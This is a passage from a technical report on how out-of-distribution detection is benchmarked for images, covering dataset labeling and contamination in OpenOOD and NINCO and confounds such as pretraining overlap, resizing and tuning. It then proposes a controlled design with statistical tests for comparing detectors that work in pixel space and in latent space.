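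Zhang and colleagues labeled datasets in the CIFAR benchmarks as near-OOD or far-OOD by their content. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for this, so for ImageNet they applied the near-OOD label to the datasets that existing detectors found harder. Lower scores on ImageNet's near-OOD data, including the gap quoted earlier for nearest neighbors on ImageNet-200, are therefore partly a result of how the labels were assigned.

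The labels also changed between versions. iNaturalist and OpenImage-O were near-OOD data for ImageNet in the 2022 version but are far-OOD in v1.5. The near-OOD AUROC of nearest neighbors on ResNet-50 features fell from 0.808 to 0.711 between the two versions, and the change of datasets is a likely reason. FPR95 is also defined differently, with ID images as the positive class in the 2022 version and OOD images in v1.5.

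No method is best on every dataset. On near-OOD data, nearest neighbors score higher than ASH, a method that prunes a classifier's activations, for CIFAR-10 (0.906 versus 0.753) but lower for ImageNet-1K (0.711 versus 0.782). A comparison of latent space and input space on CIFAR-10 alone could therefore give the opposite result from one on ImageNet.

The larger problem for comparing latent space with input space is that OpenOOD contains no unconditional generative model of images. Zhang and colleagues state that every method in v1.5 is discriminative, meaning it builds on a classifier of the in-distribution classes. They say they left out generative methods because nobody had shown that these methods scale to ImageNet, they were generally less competitive, and many require their own architectures and training procedures. Generative methods may well be less competitive, but OpenOOD cannot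 confirm this. The suite does include OpenGAN, but that method generates artificial features to train a discriminator and assigns no density to images.

Järve and colleagues filled part of this gap with their diffusion model of classifier features, which still leaves pixel models untested.

### When a blurry dog counts as in-distribution

OpenOOD v1.5 has two further benchmarks, called full-spectrum. They add synthetically corrupted ImageNet photographs, drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and newly collected ImageNet-like photographs. All of these count as ID because differences such as blur don't change the class of the object shown.

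Suppose a detector gives clean ID images lower anomaly scores than all other images but cannot tell blurry dogs, which are also ID, from unfamiliar animals. Its AUROC on the standard benchmark is 1. If half of the ID images in the full-spectrum benchmark are blurry, its AUROC there is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. A detector that also scores 1 on the standard benchmark but ignores blur would score 1 on both.

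Existing detectors react to such changes. On ImageNet-1K, the performance of a baseline that uses the classifier's highest class probability falls from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD data, and most methods drop by more than 0.10.

This test suits a classifier that should keep working on blurry pictures, but it lowers the score of a detector that flags images from a failing scanner. Bomatter and colleagues use CIFAR-10-C in the opposite way, counting corrupted images as OOD. The same noise-sensitive pixel score could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

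### Contaminated test sets

Even the labels for semantic shift can be wrong. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet-1K and counted those that contain an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out unclear cases.

| OOD set | Images that show an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
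| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping class names. Places has a class for hayfields, for example, and ImageNet has one for hay. Other errors occur by chance in individual photographs, such as a picture labeled "striped" that shows a zebra.

The contamination hurts better detectors more. A strong classifier may recognize oranges in the background of a fruit bat photo, and the benchmark then counts its confidence as an error. If a weaker classifier misses the oranges, its low confidence is counted as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the false-positive rate fell by 25.6 percentage points for the highest-probability baseline and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score.

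If a share p of the OOD images get the same scores as ID images, each of them ranks above a random ID image half the time, so even an otherwise perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 − p/2. For SSB-hard, with p = 0.416, this limit is 0.79. Averaged with the limit of 1 for a clean second dataset, it would be about 0.90 on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, not far above the 0.822 that Zhang and colleagues list as the best result.

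However, contaminated images do not always score like ID images. If they did, the corresponding limit on Textures would be 0.87, or 0.90 for a partly cleaned version in which Bitterwolf and colleagues still found 20% ID images. But the diffusion likelihood of Ding and colleagues reached 0.966 on Textures with DINO features. If that result is for the partly cleaned version, the contaminated images must have outscored at least 83% of ID images on average. The detector presumably gives high OOD scores to close-up patterns, even when they belong to an ID class such as zebra.

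Whether this is an error depends on the definition of OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues call an image OOD only if it contains no ID object, even in the background. Under the definition used here, a close-up of zebra stripes from a texture collection is OOD because it comes from another distribution. A density model that flags it is therefore correct, even if a classifier, which has a different task, recognizes a zebra.

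NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", is meant to fix the flaws in earlier tests of semantic out-of-distribution detection. It contains 5,879 images in 64 classes, more than half of which are species. The authors inspected every image themselves and discarded any with a visible or possible in-distribution object. They chose the classes to be difficult and varied, so an average over NINCO does not estimate how often a detector would fail in use.

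Bitterwolf and colleagues also provide synthetic "unit-tests", images that are unlike any photograph and imitate problems such as a camera failure. Many detectors struggled with these supposedly easy images, especially some that did well on natural ones, so good results on natural images don't guarantee that a detector will catch a camera failure.

ImageNet-OOD is a larger alternative to NINCO that also targets semantic shift. It contains 31,807 manually selected images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

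### Features, tumors and particle collisions

*ADBench* (2022) compares 30 anomaly-detection algorithms on 57 tables of data, in which each row is one item labeled normal or anomalous. Some of the larger tables come from computer vision and language datasets, with a feature vector in place of each image or text. Scores are easy to compare on these fixed features, but the benchmark can't be used to test whether the features improved detection, because it has no pixels on which to run an input-space detector.

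Ding and colleagues' tumor test uses the PatchCamelyon dataset and measures one semantic difference within a single kind of image. They chose this dataset because medical labels are expensive, so detectors that need no ID labels are attractive. All the detectors they compare work on encoder features. Adding images from other medical datasets would provide a far-OOD test but also introduce differences between scanners and hospitals.

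In particle physics, events are usually labeled as background or signal, and a simulator can supply these labels without error. The measurements in Kirichenko and colleagues' two tabular datasets already have a physical meaning, so the raw input and the learned representation differ less than they do for images. The choice of coordinates still matters, as the experiment with jet masses showed.

### What the tests cover

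In the table below, "yes" means a test's published results include that kind of score or shift. "Mixed" means semantic and covariate shift occur together, so the result cannot distinguish them.

| Test | Raw inputs | Model's own codes | Encoder features | Codes without inputs | Semantic shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dataset pairs | Yes | In some papers | In some papers | No | Mixed | Mixed |
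| Held-out classes | Yes | In some papers | In some papers | No | Yes | Little |
| 92 pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mixed | Mixed |
| OpenOOD (2022) | Few methods, no density models | No | Yes | No | Yes | Defects; mixed in far-OOD |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | No density models | No | Yes | No | Yes | Counts as ID; mixed in far-OOD |
| NINCO | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Synthetic unit-tests |
| ADBench | Tables only | Not separated | Yes | No | Not separated | Not separated |
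| PatchCamelyon | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Little |
| Particle-physics tables | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Little |
| Random codes, FashionMNIST (2019) | No | No | No | Labels from classifiers | – | – |
| Molecules and formulas (Ronen and colleagues) | No | No | No | Labels from validity checks | – | – |
| Simulated driving (Seo and colleagues) | No | No | No | Labels from the simulator | – | – |

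Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato wrote in 2019 that latent-space detection lacked suitable benchmarks, referring to the fourth column. They described input-space detection as well studied. Other papers use "latent space" to mean encoder features, so a reader could interpret the complaint in three ways, and whether suitable benchmarks exist depends on the interpretation.

Existing benchmarks now test detectors on encoder features. OpenOOD provides classifiers, data splits and dozens of competing methods, and ADBench provides the feature vectors.

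The claim that no benchmark compares detection in different spaces on the same data is only partly out of date. The 92-pair study includes scores on pixels, latent codes and classifier features, and its RealNVP results compare input space and latent space within a single model. But it covers only easy pairs and predates diffusion detectors. OpenOOD has harder pairs but no generative models of pixels. A benchmark still needs a set of pixel models trained on OpenOOD's in-distribution data, so that others can use their likelihoods and latent codes to score its near-OOD images. This looks feasible for the CIFAR benchmarks, since several papers already run diffusion models at that resolution.

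Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato meant that latent codes without corresponding inputs have no labels, and whether that is true depends on the kind of data. A benchmark does not have to label every point in latent space in advance if it has a rule that can label any point when needed. Validity checkers provide such a rule for molecules and formulas, and a simulator provides one for driving. For images, the only labels in the table come from classifiers.

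Code detection is also harder to benchmark than input detection, because a code such as (0.3, −1.2) has meaning only with its decoder, whereas an image is the same for every detector. Retraining the decoder can change what the code produces and hence its correct label. A benchmark for codes therefore has to distribute trained decoders along with the rule for labeling their outputs. It also needs several decoders, because a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on another. The 22 models of Ronen and colleagues are a start, and results vary widely across them.

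## What a fair comparison between the two spaces requires

Running pixel models and feature detectors on the same images would fill a gap in the benchmarks, but it would not show which space is better, because published detectors differ in more than the space they use. For example, nearest neighbors on DINOv2 features beat the pixel-space diffusion scores at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, but DINOv2 had also been trained on a huge collection of outside photographs, and the two methods computed their scores differently.

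### Outside data and overlap with the OOD classes

The largest imbalance is usually in the training data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a vision transformer detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.96 when CIFAR-100 was the ID data, up from a previous best of 0.85. The network had first trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and then on CIFAR-100. ImageNet-21k contains many photographs of the common animals and vehicles shown in CIFAR-10. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) criticizes such tests for measuring how much the network retains from pretraining.

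Overlap between the pretraining data and the OOD data does not always help the detector. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained only a final linear layer to classify CIFAR-100, and used 30 classes of ImageNet photographs as OOD data. For a network pretrained without labels using MoCo v2, the highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.49, while nearest neighbors on the same network's features had an AUROC of 1.00. They explain that pretraining without labels scatters the ImageNet photographs widely, so some land where the linear layer is confident about a CIFAR-100 class. Nearest neighbors uses distances to training images, which do not depend on that layer.

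The perfect score may be partly due to image size. The CIFAR-100 images had to be enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels across, which blurs them, while the ImageNet photographs were sharp. When the ID data were Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs, nearest neighbors scored between 0.96 and 0.99.

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the NINCO classes that also occur in ImageNet-21k with those that do not. Most models and methods did better on the overlapping classes, but the two groups differ in size (9 classes in one, 55 in the other) and in difficulty. Networks pretrained only on ImageNet-21k were the best detectors on both groups, so overlap cannot be the only reason for their advantage.

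Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. For tests on ImageNet classes, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (2021) replaced an ImageNet-trained encoder with CLIP, because the original encoder had been trained on the labels of those classes. CLIP avoids those labels, but its training data probably still includes the classes, since it consists of 400 million images and captions from the web. A cleaner solution is to remove the classes before pretraining. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) excluded and listed ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, which it identified with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. When retraining the encoder isn't possible, researchers can choose test data that is unlikely to resemble its training data. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025)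 recommends tissue slides and satellite images.

### Class labels

Labels can affect a comparison through the encoder's training or through the score, and Miyai and colleagues' results show both effects. With the highest class probability as the score, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with labels had an AUROC of 0.80 in the test where the MoCo v2 network had 0.49. The two networks had the same architecture and pretraining images, but their training differed in more than the use of labels. With a nearest-neighbor score, which needs no labels, both networks reached 1.00.

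Leaderboards can hide differences in training data. In one-class classification, the training data contain a single class, and every other class is an anomaly. *Critical Review for One-class Classification* (2024) examined a public ranking of methods for one-class CIFAR-10 and found that the top nine had all used data from other classes. CSI, the best method that trained on only one class, ranked tenth with an AUROC of 0.943.

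### Scoring rules, shifts and tuning

Comparing a likelihood on pixels with a nearest-neighbor distance on features changes both the scoring rule and the space. Using the same rule in both spaces is not enough to make the comparison fair, because the best rule depends on the space. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports that the set of competitive detectors changes with the geometry of the representation and the severity of the shift. The kind of shift also matters. In Bhuyan's experiments, the likelihood on ResNet-50 features was the best of three on corrupted images and the worst on CIFAR-100.

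Many detectors have settings, such as a noise level or a number of neighbors, and tuning them on OOD data gives a detector information it would not have in use. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) notes that the developers of ODIN, a widely used score for classifiers, chose its settings with OOD examples. Barkley and colleagues chose ReSCOPED's noise level by testing SVHN against CelebA, and both datasets appear in their results. The effect may be small, since they found that a broad range of noise levels worked about equally well. Separate validation data do not entirely solve the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the validation images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, and other images from that collection serve as far-OOD test data.

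One can also tune on artificial anomalies. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) describes two existing kinds, images of Gaussian noise and ID images with small changes designed to mislead the classifier. It notes that the strength of the noise or the change is then another setting to choose. Noise images could also favor settings that detect corruption over settings that detect new classes. A comparison should therefore give each space the same validation images and the same number of settings to try.

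### Image size and computation

Pixel models usually work on small images, while large encoders take bigger ones, so comparing them nearly always involves resizing. Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, shrank the same 10,000 LSUN scenes in four ways and tested detectors built on CIFAR-10 classifiers. One detector uses Gram matrices, which record how a network's activations vary together. The other, their own method AMP, measures how much a classifier's predictions for an image vary when the image is represented relative to different reference images. Each cell gives the FPR95, with ID images as the positive class, followed by the AUROC.

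| Resizing method | Gram matrices | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest pixel | 1.8% / 0.992 | 7.1% / 0.984 |
| Bilinear | 46.2% / 0.907 | 13.0% / 0.974 |
| Bicubic | 49.0% / 0.906 | 13.9% / 0.972 |
| Lanczos | 46.3% / 0.913 | 14.3% / 0.972 |

Nearest-pixel resizing copies single pixels without averaging their neighbors, which leaves jagged edges. The Gram-matrix detector ranks first only on images resized this way, presumably because it detects the edges. The safest procedure is to shrink every image to the smallest original size with one method and then enlarge the results for the encoder, as Barkley and colleagues did.

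A detector can also gain an advantage by using more computation, since a score averaged over many noisy passes is more stable than one from a single pass. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares diffusion detectors using the same trained network, preprocessing, noise levels and data splits, and counts the network evaluations each one needs. Such counts are not enough to compare detectors across spaces, because one pass through a large transformer can take far more computation than one through a small pixel model. Barkley and colleagues report that ReSCOPED adds only 5.4 milliseconds to a language model with 4 billion parameters, but this figure excludes the time taken to run the language model itself. It is the right figure for an application that already runs the model, but too low for one that would run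 it only to detect anomalies.

### A crossed design

The design below is this report's own synthesis, not a published protocol. It uses CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) data and scores every image in four spaces: raw pixels, the latent codes of a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, the features of an encoder trained without labels on CIFAR-10 alone, and the features of a large pretrained encoder such as DINOv2.

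Four rules work in all of these spaces: the nearest-neighbor distance, the Mahalanobis distance to a single mean, the log-likelihood under a diffusion model fitted to that space, and a two-sided version of the likelihood that also flags unusually high values. CIFAR-100 provides the semantic shift, CIFAR-10-C the covariate shift, and SVHN the far shift. An experimenter who adds Tiny ImageNet as a second semantic test should first remove the 1,207 images that Yang and colleagues excluded because they show CIFAR-10 classes.

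Two controls show how much of a result comes from learned features. The first is a random encoder, which has the same architecture as the encoder trained on CIFAR-10 but untrained weights. *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models* (2022) reports that features of untrained networks respond more to color and brightness than to what an image shows. If the random encoder separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN, success on that pair is weak evidence that learned features matter.

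The second control is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the pixels vary most and keeps, say, the first 128 to match a VAE with 128 latent numbers. This control is especially easy to interpret with the Mahalanobis distance, which is the same on all 3,072 components as on the pixels, so any change in AUROC must come from the components left out. The last 128 components are also worth testing, because in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020), the components of pretrained features that varied least among normal images were highly effective at revealing industrial defects.

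With the controls there are six spaces, and four rules and three shifts bring the total to 72 AUROCs. A few additional encoders separate the remaining causes:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Pixels with principal components | Fewer dimensions, without learned features |
| Principal components with VAE codes of the same size | The generative model's nonlinear compression |
| Random encoder with the encoder trained on CIFAR-10 | Training on the ID images |
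| CIFAR-10 encoder trained without labels, and with them | Class labels |
| CIFAR-10 encoder with the same network trained on outside images that exclude the OOD classes | Outside data |
| Outside images without the OOD classes, and with them | Overlap |
| Two rules in the same space | The scoring rule |

Replacing the CIFAR-10 encoder with DINOv2 changes the amount of data, the overlap, the network's size and the training method all at once. That comparison measures the total benefit of a large encoder, and the smaller steps in the table show where the benefit comes from.

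The effects of changing the space and changing the rule may not be additive, because the effect of a space can depend on the rule. In Bhuyan's results for corrupted images, for example, the choice between ResNet-50 and DINOv2 mattered far more with the likelihood than with nearest neighbors. An average over rules would hide this, so a comparison should report the result for every combination of space and rule.

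*Testing the Test* (2026) comes close to one part of this design. It applies nearest neighbors and two other standard rules to both pixels and VAE codes, on datasets split by class. On CIFAR-10 pixels, several classes had an AUROC below 0.5 and others were well above it, even though the direction of the scores was fixed. The paper attributes this instability to anomalies that have normal images as neighbors in the chosen space. Its measure of this mixing was 0.76 for CIFAR-10 pixels and 0.79 for the codes, compared with 0.24 for FashionMNIST pixels, so the VAE did not reduce the mixing on CIFAR-10. These results are a reason to report held-out classes separately and to fix the direction of every score in advance, since reversing a score after seeing the result can turn an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7.

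### Why the comparison uses ranks

Log-likelihoods from different spaces are not on a common scale. Dividing pixel values by 255 multiplies the density by 255 in each dimension. For images with 3,072 dimensions, this adds 3,072 × ln 255 ≈ 17,000 nats to every log-density, although the images and the quality of the model have not changed. The log-density of a 512-number feature vector has its own arbitrary scale, and dividing by the number of dimensions does not remove it. An encoder that compresses also has no volume term to convert the density of a code into the density of an image.

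AUROC avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores within one space, and adding 17,000 to every score does not change that order. FPR95 has the same property, provided the positive class is the same in both spaces.

### How large a difference has to be

An AUROC from a finite test set is an estimate. Hanley and McNeil (1982) gave a widely used approximation for its standard error. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ OOD items and n₀ ID items,

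SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the probability that two random OOD items both score higher than one random ID item. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the probability that one random OOD item scores higher than two random ID items.

With 1,000 items of each kind and A = 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The three terms in the brackets are 0.09, 8.17 and 42.59. Dividing their sum by a million gives a variance of 0.0000509, so the standard error is about 0.007.

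Suppose two detectors, each tested on its own 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, have AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91. The standard error of the gap is √2 × 0.0071 ≈ 0.010, as large as the gap. Two equally good detectors would differ by at least this much about a third of the time. Detecting a true gap of 0.01 with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would require about 8,000 images of each kind per detector.

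Testing both detectors on the same images usually helps, because an unusually hard sample lowers both AUROCs. If r is the correlation between the two estimates, then

SE_gap² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂

With r = 0.8, the standard error of the gap falls from 0.010 to 0.0045, so a gap of 0.01 is more than twice its standard error. With r = 0.3, the standard error falls only to 0.0084. The correlation between detectors in different spaces may be closer to 0.3 than to 0.8, since the rank correlations between Bhuyan's encoders were all below 0.4.

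A standard paired test, by DeLong and colleagues (1988), estimates the variance of the gap in AUROC between two detectors from the data. For each OOD image, it computes the share of ID images that score lower under each detector, then takes the difference between the two shares. It does the same for each ID image with the share of OOD images that score higher. The estimated variance of the gap is the variance of the first set of differences divided by n₁, the number of OOD images, plus the variance of the second set divided by n₀, the number of ID images.

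Neither test accounts for differences between training runs. Suppose five pixel models, identical except for their random starting weights, have AUROCs of 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. Their standard deviation is 0.016, so their mean has a standard error of 0.007, regardless of the number of test images. If five feature models vary as much, the gap between the two means has a standard error of 0.010. Repeated runs should retrain the encoder as well as the density model. Retraining DINOv2 is impractical, and results from retraining only the density model apply only to the encoder used.

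With 72 AUROCs, 72 tests at the 5% level would produce between three and four significant gaps by chance on average, even if there were no real differences. Researchers should therefore commit to the comparisons in the table above before seeing the results, and treat the others as exploratory.

### A test for latent codes

Latent codes that do not come from encoding an input need a separate test. This test is also a proposal, and it should use several independently trained decoders that generate molecules or formulas, because a program can check those outputs.

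The experimenter makes test codes by stepping away from training codes in random directions. If the typical distance between neighboring training codes is h, the steps could be 0, h/2, h, 2h, 4h and 8h. A step away from one training code can lead toward another, so the experimenter should then measure the distance from each test code to the nearest training code and group the test codes by that distance. Test codes can also come from points halfway between training codes, which can fall into gaps, and from the points where an optimizer stops. The optimizer's codes matter most in practice because an optimizer, unlike random steps, moves toward high predictions, including mistaken ones.

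The program labels each code by whether its most likely output is valid. Detectors should get a separate AUROC within each distance band. If nearly all close codes are valid and nearly all distant ones invalid, distance alone would give an excellent AUROC when all the bands are pooled. Within a band, distance is almost useless, so a good score has to reflect what the decoder does. Estimates of sampling error should resample the training codes and keep all the codes that start from each one together.

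Novelty needs its own score. An output is new if it is valid and absent from the training set. For molecules, the program must first convert every string to a standard form, since CCO and OCC both describe ethanol. Imagine two detectors that each accept 300 of 1,000 codes:

| | Valid | Copies of training molecules | Valid and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 285 | 190 | 95 |
| Detector B | 240 | 40 | 200 |

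Detector A has higher validity than detector B, 95% against 80%, but B yields more than twice as many new molecules. Combining the two measures into a single score requires choosing how many invalid strings to accept for each new molecule, and that choice depends on how much effort it takes to check the strings.

The test should include scores that use only the latent vector and scores that use the decoder, to show whether running the decoder is worth the extra computation.

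### Objections

A practitioner choosing a detector can use any available encoder, and has no reason to give up an advantage that comes from outside data for the sake of a controlled comparison. *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data* (2021) gives results for 20 one-class tests in which features learned from ImageNet without labels averaged 0.926, compared with 0.896 for CSI, which learns from the normal data.

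However, whether the advantage carries over to new data depends on its cause. If it comes from overlap with the OOD classes, it may disappear for images from a new type of scanner. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that CLIP and DINOv2 beat encoders trained only on ImageNet by a large margin, but that DINOv2 still does poorly on certain categories, which may be rare in its training data. Average performance can therefore mislead a practitioner with unusual data.

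Some of the best pixel scores have no natural equivalent for features, so applying the same scoring rules to every space may seem unfair. A fair study therefore also publishes a second comparison, in which each space uses the rule that did best on the shared validation data. Readers can use the first comparison to see the effect of changing the space and the second to choose a complete detector.

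The comparison takes considerable computation, but some parts need far more than others. Nearest neighbors and the Mahalanobis distance need no training beyond the encoder, and adding a shift needs only more test images. Training one diffusion model for each of six spaces, with five repeats, makes 30 models. Only five of them work on pixels, and Ding and colleagues trained a feature model in about 12 minutes. Training the encoders on outside images, with and without the OOD classes, takes the most computation. Small images reduce it, and the pretraining experiment that removed CIFAR-10's classes used a shrunken version of ImageNet. A laboratory without enough computing power even for this could leave out the test of overlap and still separate the effects of dimension, labels and scoring rule.
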